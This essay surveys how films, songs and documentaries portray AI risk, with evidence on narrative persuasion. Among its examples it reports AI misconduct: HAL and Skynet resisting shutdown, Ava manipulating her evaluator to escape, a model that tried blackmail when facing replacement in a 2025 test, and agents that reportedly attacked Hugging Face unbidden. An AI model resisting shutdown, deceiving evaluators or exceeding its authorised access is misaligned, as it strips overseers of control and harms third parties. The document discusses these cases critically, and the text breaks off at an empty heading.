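# Art, Music and Popular Culture as Ways to Communicate AI Risk, and the Evidence on Whether They Change Opinion

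## AI risk as a subject for stories, and how stories may change minds

AI risk here means the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Films, novels, songs, games and internet memes have carried the idea for decades, some made to entertain and some to warn. People disagree about what these works have achieved. Some think stories are the best way to reach a public that will never read a technical report, others think stories mislead people or put them off, and others doubt that stories change much at all.

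### The risk, and why it is hard to picture

Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. If such a system were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Researchers call a risk existential if it could lead to human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

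The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment slightly more broadly, as any propensity of a system to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Misalignment in this sense already exists on a small scale. For instance, an early version of one leading chatbot produced a message threatening to blackmail, hack and expose a user, which nobody had intended. According to the same report, it is unclear whether incidents like this foreshadow anything worse.

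An AI catastrophe has no precedent, so campaigners have nothing comparable to the photographs of Hiroshima that campaigners against nuclear weapons can show people. The danger is also abstract (a mismatch between what software does and what people wanted from it), and most of it lies in the future, at an unknown date. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, people in AI policy often treat loss of control as speculative and closer to science fiction.

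Fiction has more room to influence opinion when a technology is still mostly speculation. *Learning From Fiction* (2009), an article about nanotechnology and biotechnology, explains that people then form their opinions from experts who contradict one another, slanted media coverage, and stories about possible futures. Those stories can affect which developments people expect, how they weigh risks against benefits, and which outcomes they want.

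### Works made to entertain and works made to warn

A commercial work is a film, series, book or song made chiefly to entertain, whatever its content implies about AI. *The Terminator*, in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity, is the obvious example. A campaign work is one made chiefly to inform or warn. The short film *Slaughterbots* is a clear case. As the World Economic Forum's *Science fiction could save us from bad technology* (2019) recounts, academics and activists released it in November 2017 as a warning about advanced AI, and it quickly went viral. It shows swarms of tiny drones killing thousands of people for their political beliefs. (The drones do what somebody wants them to do, so the film is about misuse of AI more than misalignment.)

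The distinction matters because commercial and campaign works succeed by different standards. A studio film succeeds if it sells enough tickets. Any effect on opinion is a by-product, so it would be odd to call the film a failed warning if it changed no minds. A campaign work is made to change minds and can be judged on whether it does. A large audience isn't enough to show this, because millions of people can share a video without changing their minds.

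Works designed to educate and works designed to entertain persuade about equally well, according to the broadest evidence on the question. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 randomised comparisons involving 24,380 people. The literature search covered 2009 to 2020, and about two thirds of the papers dealt with health or prejudice. Exposure to a story, compared with no message or an unrelated one, had an average effect of 0.236 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 59th percentile. The average effect was 0.233 for works designed to educate and 0.241 for works designed to entertain.

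That tie is hard to interpret. Researchers mostly tested the educational works in the field, where effects tend to be smaller, and the entertainment in laboratories. Almost all the studies on reducing prejudice, the outcome that changed most, used existing entertainment. Both imbalances favour entertainment, so educational works might do better in a like-for-like test, but nobody had run one when Rahmani and colleagues wrote.

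### How a story might change a mind

Narrative persuasion is a change in beliefs or attitudes caused by following a story. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes a narrative as a connected series of events, typically with characters whose actions cause what happens next, and contrasts it with a list of arguments. Researchers have proposed several ways a narrative might persuade, which lead to quite different expectations about an AI film.

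**Transportation** is absorption in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that absorbed readers argue back less, that the story comes to feel like something they lived through, and that they grow attached to its characters and so adopt some of their beliefs. In three of their four experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The more absorbed readers held more beliefs in line with the story, and in an experiment with 69 readers they also found fewer false notes in the text. Readers who already agreed with the story might simply have been more absorbed by it, so in the last experiment, with 258 participants and another story, Green and Brock used reading instructions to reduce absorption. Agreement with the story fell too. Labelling a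 story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

On this account, an AI film should persuade absorbed viewers more than distracted ones, and knowing that it's only a film should give little protection. It is less certain how much absorption contributes to persuasion. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 studies that compared a story with a non-narrative message. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations immediately after exposure, but the effect through transportation, or absorption in the story, was only about 0.01 standard deviations, and they could not detect this effect at later measurement.

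**Identification** happens when viewers temporarily lose awareness of themselves and take on a character's perspective and goals. It often accompanies transportation, though Green and Appel treat the two as distinct. An AI film's effect would then depend on which character the audience identifies with. Viewers who identify with an engineer trying to shut the system down should leave more wary of AI. If the most likeable character is the machine, the same process should leave them warmer towards it, even if the film ends badly for the humans. *The effect of audience–character similarity on identification with narrative characters* notes that experiments manipulating similarity have given inconsistent results, so film-makers may not be able to rely on a protagonist who resembles the audience to create identification.

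**Cultivation** is the slow shaping of beliefs by repeated exposure to similar media content. If AI films work this way, a single film should have almost no effect, thirty years of films about rebellious machines might have a large one, and heavy viewers should hold different beliefs from light viewers. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) raise a similar concern in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, arguing that entertainment companies often value profit over accuracy and that people who consume a lot of their output can absorb a skewed picture. Cultivation is hard to test because researchers can't assign people to watch three decades of films.

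**Priming** means making an idea more available to someone just before they answer a question. Someone who answers a survey about AI right after watching a film about a robot takeover will have robots in mind, and may rate a takeover as more likely than they otherwise would. If priming is the cause, that rating should soon fall back. Researchers who survey viewers only as they leave the cinema would be unable to tell this effect from persuasion.

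Many people already have ideas about AI that stories could prime. When Nader and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 to describe AI in one word, 36.7% gave an answer related to robots or androids. In a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev concluded from participants' written answers that threatening computers and killer robots from entertainment give people a foundation for understanding AI.

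**Agenda-setting** is influence over what people think and talk about, which can change even when their opinions do not. Rahmani and colleagues point to experiments on television news, published by Iyengar, Peters and Kinder in 1982, that found this pattern. An AI film that worked this way would not change viewers' estimates of the danger, but more of them would name AI as an important issue. Journalists would write about the issue, and viewers would talk about it with people who had not seen the film.

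There is little evidence on stories, as opposed to news. Only four studies in the pooled sample measured how important people thought an issue was. The average effect was 0.163, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.129 to 0.455, so the true effect could be sizeable or zero.

Stories may also have an advantage because people choose to watch them. Rahmani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between stories and non-narrative messages with the same content once people were exposed to them. They suggest that the main strength of stories may be drawing large and varied audiences, including people who would avoid a lecture on the subject. Stories can also fail to persuade. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) exposed people to conspiracy-themed fiction and found no persuasive effect.

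### What would count as changing someone's mind

"The film changed minds" can mean several things, and some are much easier to achieve than others. Roughly in order of difficulty, they are:

- **Awareness.** A viewer learns that some people fear a catastrophe from AI, and could explain why.
- **A higher probability estimate.** A viewer who gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance now gives it 5%.
- **Concern.** The viewer minds. This can come apart from the estimate, since people can accept that a danger is likely and give it no further thought, or worry more without revising any number.
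- **Support for a policy.** The viewer favours, say, a licence for the largest AI systems. A worried viewer who distrusts regulators may not.
- **Action.** The viewer writes to a legislator, gives money or changes jobs.
- **A change that lasts.** Any of the above is still there months later.

The order is only a reasonable guess. In the pooled experiments, the average effect was 0.316 for beliefs, 0.276 for attitudes, 0.299 for intentions and 0.21 for behaviour, and the margins of error overlap heavily. Behaviour did change, and by more than a pessimist would expect. But in many of these studies the behaviour was something a person can do next week, such as getting a cancer screening or a vaccination. An ordinary viewer can take few steps like these on AI risk.

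Rahmani and colleagues observe that stories tend to change attitudes only on the specific issues they depict, and that few experiments have shown stories shifting people's broader values. A film about killer robots might therefore raise support for banning them without changing opinion on licensing AI developers. *Learning From Fiction* warns that beliefs taken from fiction can influence support for regulation and funding in ways that have little to do with the actual issues.

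The average effect was 0.268 when researchers measured it immediately and 0.199 when they waited more than a day. These figures come from different sets of studies, but almost every study that measured the same outcome both early and late also found a decline. Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage of stories over other messages persisted at follow-ups averaging 62 days, which they interpret as both kinds of message fading at the same pace.

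### Three ways to study 100 viewers

Suppose 100 people see a new film in which an AI escapes its makers' control, and we want to find out whether it changed their minds. The numbers in this example are invented.

A researcher could survey the 100 viewers a week later, along with 100 people who didn't see the film. If 60 of the viewers and 40 of the others said they worried about an AI catastrophe, the survey would show a correlation but not its cause. The film may have made viewers worry, or people who already worried may have been more likely to see it. The second possibility is called self-selection, which means that people choose works that suit views they already hold.

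Real surveys have the same weakness. Among the Americans whom Nader and colleagues questioned, 24% of those who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically believed that AI could take over the world, against 19% of those who thought it unrealistic. Films may have taught the first group to expect a takeover, or people who expect one may find the films realistic for that reason. (The gap is small enough, on those counts alone, to be chance.)

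In a pre-post survey, researchers ask the same people the same question before and after they see a film. If 50 of the 100 viewers are worried before the film and 60 are worried after it, then half of the 20-point gap between viewers and non-viewers already existed before the film. The film appears to account for the other ten points, but without a comparison group, researchers can't rule out other explanations. Some viewers may have guessed what answer the researcher wanted and given it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Priming could produce the same rise, and so could simply having thought about the question for two hours. If the second survey comes a month later, news about AI during that month could also have affected the answers.

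In a randomised experiment, a researcher might draw lots to assign 50 people to watch a film about AI and 50 to watch one about a shipwreck. Suppose that afterwards 29 of the first group (58%) and 26 of the second (52%) are worried. Because the groups differed only by chance beforehand, any difference beyond what chance would produce is due to the film. But with 50 people in each group, chance can easily produce a difference of much more than six points. The margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the film may have had a strong effect, had no effect, or made people less worried. To detect a true six-point effect reliably, the researcher would need roughly a thousand people per group.

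Even a large experiment of this kind measures only the film's effect on people who have agreed to watch it. Demand effects can arise here too, if viewers of the AI film guess the study's purpose. In the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled, the average effect was 0.322 in laboratories and 0.112 in field settings closer to ordinary life, and the confidence interval for the field studies included zero.

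## AI threats in commercial films, television and pop songs

The best-known films about AI threats differ a good deal in what they could teach an audience about AI risk. In some, the machine kills people because it fears or despises them. In others, people give it a job and then get in the way, which is closer to what worries researchers about misalignment.

### HAL and Skynet

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter, with two astronauts awake and three in hibernation. HAL reports a fault in an antenna part, but the astronauts can find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them and agree to disconnect HAL if it has made a mistake. HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills one of them outside the ship, switches off the life support of the three sleepers, and refuses to let the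 last man, Dave Bowman, back in, saying the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it". Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL's memory piece by piece while it begs him to stop.

HAL wants the mission to succeed, as its makers did. Once it is off, a recorded briefing starts to play, and Bowman learns that HAL had known the real purpose of the voyage all along. Kubrick explains no further. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with him, gave the reason in his novel of the same title: HAL's makers had designed it to report information accurately, and its superiors then ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from the two men it worked with. It couldn't do both. (With the crew dead, it would also have had nobody left to lie to.)

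HAL's story is a good match for misalignment. Nobody intended HAL to kill, but it can't finish its mission if it is disconnected, so it has a reason to resist. The story works without any malice, although an Associated Press list of AI films, carried by WTOP, describes HAL as "maliciously eliminating the astronauts". That misreading is easy to make because the film barely includes the novel's explanation. Kubrick's version is less realistic about the off switch, since there is only one HAL on board and a man with a hand tool can reach it.

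Skynet, the military network in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), barely appears in the film. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, describes it in a few lines of dialogue. It ran American defences, "got smart", and came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet attacks in self-defence rather than as the aggressor. When it becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing the Russian counterattack will kill them.

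In the Terminator films, people respond to Skynet with a long war against the machines and with time travel. In the second film, the heroes also blow up the laboratory whose research would lead to Skynet.

Researchers would recognise the problem in the shutdown scene from James Cameron's Terminator films. A system with almost any goal has some reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal if they do. Giving software command of weapons without time for anyone to overrule it is also a real concern. Cameron makes self-awareness the trigger, but a system wouldn't need to be conscious to resist shutdown. An AI with nuclear missiles would hardly need the humanoid robots that people remember from the films, and some researchers complain that the robots distract from the risk.

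### Ava and the Entity

Most of Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) takes place in one remote house. Nathan, who founded a search-engine company, invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to judge whether Ava, a robot Nathan has built, is conscious. Ava lives behind glass and flirts with Caleb. She also causes power cuts that turn off Nathan's cameras, and during them she tells Caleb not to trust Nathan. Caleb finds out that Nathan means to erase her mind to build the next model, and agrees to help her escape.

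Nathan then tells Caleb that the real test was whether Ava would use the one way out he had given her, which was to make Caleb want to free her. He thinks he has uncovered the plan in time, but Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors. Ava and another robot kill Nathan. Ava leaves Caleb locked in the house and goes to a busy city junction to watch people, as she had said she wanted to do.

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina*, the AI Ava escapes with the help of Caleb, the man whose job is to evaluate her. Real testers face a similar problem, because a system may behave well in a test in order to pass. On NPR's radio segment *Cineplexity* in September 2026, science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel discussed the film as a case of AI going wrong "despite the best intentions" of its creators. That description is too kind to Ava's creator, Nathan, who imprisons her, gives her every reason to escape and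 hopes that she will try. Garland also leaves out the institutions around a real AI system. Nathan has no board, regulator or colleague who could tell him to stop, and the film spends much of its time on Caleb's attraction to Ava when it might have included a second evaluator.

The villain of the two latest *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), is the Entity, a program for sabotaging computer systems. It has escaped into the world's military, intelligence and financial networks, where it can alter any digital record. It erases a man from live airport surveillance and imitates a colleague's voice over the radio to send the hero, Ethan Hunt, the wrong way. Intelligence agencies respond by having a roomful of typists copy files onto paper. In the second film, the Entity takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another, gathers human followers,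 and plans to survive the coming war in a secure data vault.

Governments want to capture the Entity and use it, because whoever controlled it could decide what everyone else believes. Hunt wants to destroy it. This disagreement is the most realistic part of the two films, because a state could easily want a dangerous AI for itself. The faked voices and doctored footage are realistic too, although in real life a person is usually behind them. The ending is much less plausible. Hunt has to recover the original source code from a sunken submarine, and his team then traps the whole program in a single storage device. Software that had spread through the world's networks would have copies, and destroying one would leave the rest. It is also unclear why the Entity wants a nuclear war.

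When *Dead Reckoning* came out, AI was a point of dispute in the Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes. A reviewer for KQED thought the industry's anxiety had begun to show on screen, in the film's AI villain and in *The Creator*, where humanoid robots become powerful enough to wipe out Los Angeles with a nuclear weapon. Writers and actors feared for their jobs rather than for human survival, but a robot uprising can represent either fear.

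### *Artificial*

Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* (2026) is a comedy drama about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It leads up to the days in November 2023 when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Simon Rich, a former *Saturday Night Live* writer, wrote the script.

The central figure of *Artificial* is Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist. The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie* recounts that he arrives at the Toronto office of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton in 2003, convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person in every area, is possible in his lifetime. Hinton wants to know that AGI is safe before anyone builds it. Sutskever is impatient, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk try to recruit him for a new company. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its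 scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) describes a plot in which OpenAI starts with ethical ideals and Altman pushes it to grow at their expense.

The AI itself does worrying things without much of a plan. ABC Audio's *Andrew Garfield is Sam Altman in 'Artificial' official trailer* (2026) describes a trailer in which the staff find that their chatbot can lie. Mira Murati, the head of technology, warns Altman that it can manipulate people, and he answers that he is aware. When colleagues object that they are moving too fast, he replies that Musk would get to AGI much faster, according to The Indian Express' *Artificial trailer* (2026).

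That reply accurately describes a real problem. If each developer believes that a worse one is close behind, none of them has a reason to slow down, even if all of them are frightened. The nearest thing to pulling the plug is the board's decision to fire Altman, which lasts a few days. None of the older films shows this competition between developers, because their machines come from a single inventor or government project.

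Monica Castillo of The A.V. Club gave Guadagnino's film a B and found that the science came second to the human drama. In ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026), Olga Artemyeva read the film as arguing that the dangers of AI stem from the moral failures of the people who make it. The drawback is that a viewer could reasonably conclude that AI would be safe with better people in charge. But if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend, decent and careful people could lose control of one too.

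Amazon MGM Studios was going to release *Artificial* but withdrew on 19 June 2026, when the film was nearly finished. A spokesperson said it would be "better served if it were released by a different studio", and Amazon gave no other reason. TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie* reported that Amazon had invested $50 billion in OpenAI four months earlier. But according to The Washington Times (2026), the deal of 27 February was for $15 billion at first and up to $35 billion more under certain conditions.

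Many people concluded that Amazon dropped the film because of its deal with OpenAI, but the evidence is circumstantial. Bleeding Cool's *Artificial* (2026) mentions reports that Amazon disliked the portrayal of Altman and Musk, and that the film was testing badly. Variety (2026) understood that the test screenings had gone very well, and that Amazon had seen early versions of the script before Guadagnino joined. If so, the unflattering portrayal of Altman can't have been a complete surprise to Amazon, and the OpenAI deal is the more obvious thing to have changed. Still, studios also drop films for commercial reasons. Netflix, A24, Focus Features and Mubi all looked at this one and declined to buy it, according to Movieplayer.it's *Luca Guadagnino farà il film sull'IA e Sam Altman*, which puts the budget at about $40 million. Neon, an independent distributor, bought it at the end of June.

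*Artificial* opens in selected American cinemas on 25 December 2026 and more widely on 8 January 2027. It opens in the United Kingdom and Ireland on 22 January 2027 (Hibbs, 2026, *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release date*) and in Italy on 3 February (Atom Heart Magazine, 2026, *Artificial di Guadagnino esce in Italia il 3 febbraio*). Reports of the release date differ because they refer to different countries.

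The film premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026, and the first reactions were enthusiastic and alarmed. In posts included in Filmweb's *Pierwsze reakcje na "Artificial" Luki Guadagnino* (2026), Jada Yuan describes a horror comedy about the destruction of humanity, and Joshua Rothkopf compares the film's vision to *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, found the film despairing but exhilarating.

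Longer reviews were more mixed. The critic in TheWrap's *'Artificial' Review* thought the film made an abstract doomsday tangible and so more frightening, though it was clumsily didactic at times. Artemyeva disliked it. She thought Sutskever had only one trait and existed to serve the plot, and that the film's moral world was so black and white that even the clever characters had to be made stupid to keep the message clear. If she is right, the film may also be less persuasive, since viewers can hardly identify with such a thinly drawn character.

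TheWrap's critic also doubted that anyone still needs to be told to fear AI, and Artemyeva expected almost everyone to praise the film because almost everyone already agrees that AI could destroy humanity. Neither claim came from a survey, and festival critics aren't typical viewers. But if ordinary audiences are already as worried, the film can't raise their concern much.

Audiences may also choose not to see such films. Fuster (2026) reported in *Logged Out* that Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning*, a new drama about Facebook, took $5.5 million in its opening weekend in October 2026, about a quarter of *The Social Network*'s 2010 opening. He attributed this to a trend of audiences rejecting films about troubled times.

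*Artificial* is a commercial film, but some of the people who made it talk like campaigners. Eastern Eye reported that Andrew Garfield, who plays Altman, said on the red carpet, "I wish we could give it even more teeth", and spoke of the need to draw attention to the people to whom society gives so much power.

### Three songs

Songwriters have only a few minutes, so they tend to rely on stories listeners already know. In David Bowie's "Saviour Machine" (1970), a president gives the world a machine that ends war and hunger, and people treat its answers as law. The machine gets bored, considers starting a plague or a war, and pleads with people to stop believing in it before it kills them all. Boredom is an odd motive for a computer, and a machine that begs people to distrust it is the opposite of the deceptive systems researchers fear. But Bowie describes the handover of power well. People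 let the machine make their decisions because it works, and they have stopped deciding things for themselves by the time it turns on them.

"The Humans Are Dead" is a comic song that the New Zealand comedy duo Flight of the Conchords performed in cardboard robot costumes in the first episode of their television series in 2007. It is set in the year 2000, which the song describes as the distant future, after robots have killed everyone with poison gas. Humans had made the robots work unreasonable hours, and the robots' programming determined that killing the humans was the most efficient answer. When one robot suggests talking to the humans and working together, the other reminds him that they are dead.

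The joke depends on an audience that has seen this plot many times. It also describes one AI risk fairly exactly, that a machine will solve a problem in a way no human would have accepted. It is unclear whether the song has ever made anyone who laughed at it worry about AI, and a listener could just as easily conclude that the whole idea is silly.

Grimes's "We Appreciate Power" (2018), with the singer Hana, celebrates AI, at least on the surface. The singers pledge allegiance to the world's most powerful computer, promise that AI will reward its supporters once it rules, and tell the listener to submit. Grimes presented the song as the work of a girl group that makes propaganda for AI, and said listeners would be less likely to have their offspring deleted by future AI rulers. She was alluding to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes everyone who knew it might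 exist and didn't help build it.

In the song, people let the AI out, so it does not need to escape. Some want to be on the winning side, and others are afraid not to be. Most of the films leave out this possibility, though the Entity's followers come close. Listeners can hear the song as satire if they know Grimes's explanation, but otherwise they may hear an advertisement.

### Old films in the news of 2026

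In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. NPR's segment on killer AI in films aired later that month. Its presenter, Elissa Nadworny, opened by saying that film lovers had already seen this story.

Her colleague Scott Detrow had been thinking about *The Terminator* for about two years. He connected it to the war in Ukraine, where AI was operating more and more drones, and said the films' lesson was that an AI with too much power will seize control and come to kill you. The comparison conflates two dangers, since only Skynet, the AI in the films, turns on its owners. Detrow didn't think AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear silos.

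Brumfiel went back to the end of *Ex Machina*, when the audience realises that it never knew what Ava was thinking. It made him think of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to do it, he said, but they had a task and this was how they went about it. He spoke of 1,200 agents working together. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, put the number that joined the attack at about 700 out of roughly 1,200, in an investigation it published in August.)

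As Brumfiel describes them, the agents resemble HAL more than Ava because they were pursuing an assignment, not their freedom. Investigators could also read the agents' messages to one another, which Brumfiel found zany and weird, while Caleb had no such record to consult. Brumfiel ended by doubting that the world was headed for the *Terminator* scenario just yet.

In this broadcast, the news prompted journalists to return to the films. That shows how readily the films come to mind when people look for a way to talk about AI, but it can't show whether the films had already made anyone more worried.

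James Cameron has described *The Terminator* as a warning about AI. "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen," he said in 2023, in a remark quoted by the Associated Press. He has a point, because the film introduced millions of people to the idea of a military AI turning on its makers decades before most of them had used AI. But he has also said that the film began with a fever dream about a metal skeleton coming out of a fire, and most of it is a chase. Reese has only a few lines about Skynet, the film's AI, and he doesn't say what anyone in 1984 should have done differently.

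## Films, novels, songs and memes made by people worried about AI

People who worry about AI risk have made films, novels, songs and jokes about it. Some are for people who have never thought about the subject. Others are for people who already agree and enjoy singing or laughing about it together, so a small audience doesn't make them failures. The most ambitious attempt to reach everybody else is a documentary from 2026.

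### *The AI Doc*

Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* with Charlie Tyrell. Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, co-produced it. According to an Associated Press report on WTOP, the two teams began discussing a film during an Oscar season and thought they might finish it in a year, but it took almost three.

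Much of that time went on getting people to talk. Ted Tremper, a producer who had worked on *The Daily Show*, sent more than 80 emails to leading figures in AI and got six replies. Those six people eventually helped him reach the heads of the companies. The team interviewed more than 40 people on camera, which produced some 3,300 pages of transcripts. (ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) puts the number of interviewees at more than 30, perhaps because some didn't make the final cut.)

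Tremper said viewers need no prior knowledge of the subject to follow the film, and that his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, understood it. Roher appears on screen as a stand-in for the audience. His wife was pregnant with their first child during filming, and he wanted to know what kind of world the boy would live in.

*Movie Review*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the fullest account of what happens in the film. Roher begins by asking his interviewees whether they would have a child now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, says he won't. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says people should do whatever they would have done anyway, and the optimists say there has never been a better time to be born.

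The worried interviewees then make their case. Jeffrey Ladish explains that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI could harm people without hating them, much as road builders destroy an anthill that is in the way. Connor Leahy argues that making things smarter than ourselves is dangerous on its face. thezvi could not remember anyone using the word "alignment". That suits a film for beginners, since Ladish's anthill point is the core of the problem and needs no technical vocabulary.

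Metro Weekly's *The AI Doc Explores Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a story that leaves Roher speechless, in which an AI model facing replacement tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair. The story matches a test that Anthropic published in 2025, in which the engineer and the affair were fictional. A viewer who doesn't realize this will think that what happened was worse than it was.

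By this point Roher is frightened and says he wants a reason to feel better. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and Beff Jezos, a pseudonymous campaigner for faster AI development, give him one, saying that technology has made life better throughout history and that people have always been afraid of it. thezvi points out that this doesn't answer Ladish or Leahy. Technology's good record is some evidence about the next tool, but weak evidence about a machine that can outthink its owners.

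The economist Robin Hanson noted that there are better arguments against the danger than anyone made in the film. An optimist could have said, for example, that AI systems improve in steps small enough for developers to find and fix problems along the way. Without such arguments, viewers hear reasons to worry but only a hopeful attitude in reply. Roher seems to have recorded what the optimists wanted to say, so the fault may be more theirs than his.

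The film then features critics with other complaints, including the linguist Emily Bender and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. This part covers faked videos, inequality and data centres' water use. The next part is about the race between companies. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, wants a narrow path between letting everyone build whatever they like and stopping altogether. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says a halt would work only if everyone joined it, including China.

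Roher also interviews Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman about their own responsibility. Elon Musk agreed to appear but became too busy, and Mark Zuckerberg did not take part. Altman's plan for safety is to release systems gradually, test them, and use OpenAI's lead over its rivals. Amodei would like governments to help with coordination, and Hassabis thinks coordination has to be international. Roher doesn't press any of the three very hard. thezvi thinks this was wise, because Roher lacked the knowledge for a tougher interview and friendly questions kept them talking. But it also means that viewers hear Altman's plan without learning whether it would work.

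Roher's film seems to end on hopeful pictures of babies, but in the real ending he tells viewers that the future is undecided, that they should call their representatives in Congress, and that countries should negotiate a treaty. He also gives them a link to follow. The economist Tyler Cowen, who otherwise liked the film more than he had expected, objected that the national security establishment will make the final decisions whatever the public does. thezvi replied that this is only bound to be true if everyone believes it.

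Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a web page for people who have just seen the film, has a discussion guide, a policy report and an invitation to join a "Human Movement". It also lists seven principles, including testing products before release, legal liability, protecting meaningful work and keeping people's data from being exploited. Another is that countries should agree on limits to AI, but the explanation concerns surveillance, manipulation and attempts to destabilise other countries. None of the seven mentions extinction or an AI that nobody can control.

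Campaigning this way makes sense because far more people care about jobs and privacy than about superintelligence. But a viewer alarmed by Yudkowsky would find little in the campaign about what had alarmed them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published its own answers for viewers. MIRI holds that present safety techniques won't prevent a catastrophe and that an international treaty has to stop companies from building superintelligence.

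Roher uses "apocaloptimist" for someone who expects both good and bad from AI and thinks people can still influence the outcome. Before the release, he told the Associated Press that he thought things would be OK if we were careful enough. By October he sounded less sure. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview broadcast after a summer of AI hacking incidents, he said he was "really scared" and struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life.

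Most critics recommended the film, but they took different things from it. The reviewer for Metro Weekly found the pessimists more believable than the optimists, mainly because the optimists stand to profit. That judgement is about motives and doesn't depend on whether Ladish was right about power and goals. The lesson in Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* is almost the opposite, that AGI isn't inevitable and that people can push back against companies by refusing their products. Its critic found little new in the film and wanted to hear more from Gebru.

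The Santa Barbara Independent's *Ghosts in the Machine, and the Closet* (2026) calls Roher's film "alternately entertaining and enervating" and also a must-see. The critic lists military mistakes, the taking of creative work, lost jobs and energy use as frightening prospects, but not human extinction, which several of Roher's interviewees consider likely.

The film's balance explains some of this. ScreenAnarchy's reviewer at first found it frustratingly noncommittal, then decided that this reflected how uncertain everyone is. According to LiFO's *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες και βάζει τους ισχυρότερους ανθρώπους*, the New York Times critic found the film often interesting but ultimately more confusing than clarifying, while Variety's thought it terrifying and necessary. The balance did appeal to people on both sides. Beff Jezos called the film pretty balanced, and Rob Bensinger of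 MIRI highly recommended it, although the two disagree about nearly everything else.

Focus Features opened *The AI Doc* in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. According to The Numbers, it took $646,020 in its first weekend, or $822 per cinema, and takings fell 61% the next weekend. The total had reached $1,271,825 by 9 April. At $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 people. Harris had told the Associated Press he hoped the film would be something like *An Inconvenient Truth* for AI. Al Gore's climate documentary took about $24 million in American cinemas in 2006, nearly twenty times as much.

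Many more people may have seen it at home. It was on sale for home viewing from 14 April and reached the streaming service Peacock on 15 May, according to Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026). It came to Netflix in the United States on 15 September, according to Moore's *Sundance Documentary 'The AI Doc' Sets September Netflix Release* (2026). The Center for Humane Technology announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see it conveniently. That is the number of people with access. There is no reliable public figure for how many watched it, so the audience could be 200,000 or 20 million.

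Netflix has since made its own documentary, *AI Gone Wild*, described in Pozirekides (2026), *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack*. It appeared on 12 October as part of a series on recent news, and reconstructs the July attack on Hugging Face with AI-generated voices for the OpenAI agents. The showrunner, Steve Yaccino, wanted each agent to sound different because the agents had disagreed with one another and used emotional words. The voices make the attack easier to follow, but they also turn the agents into characters, and audiences tend to assume that characters have feelings and grudges. Although the film is a commercial work, a viewer could learn more about misalignment from it than from most campaign films, because the events are real.

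### Two short films

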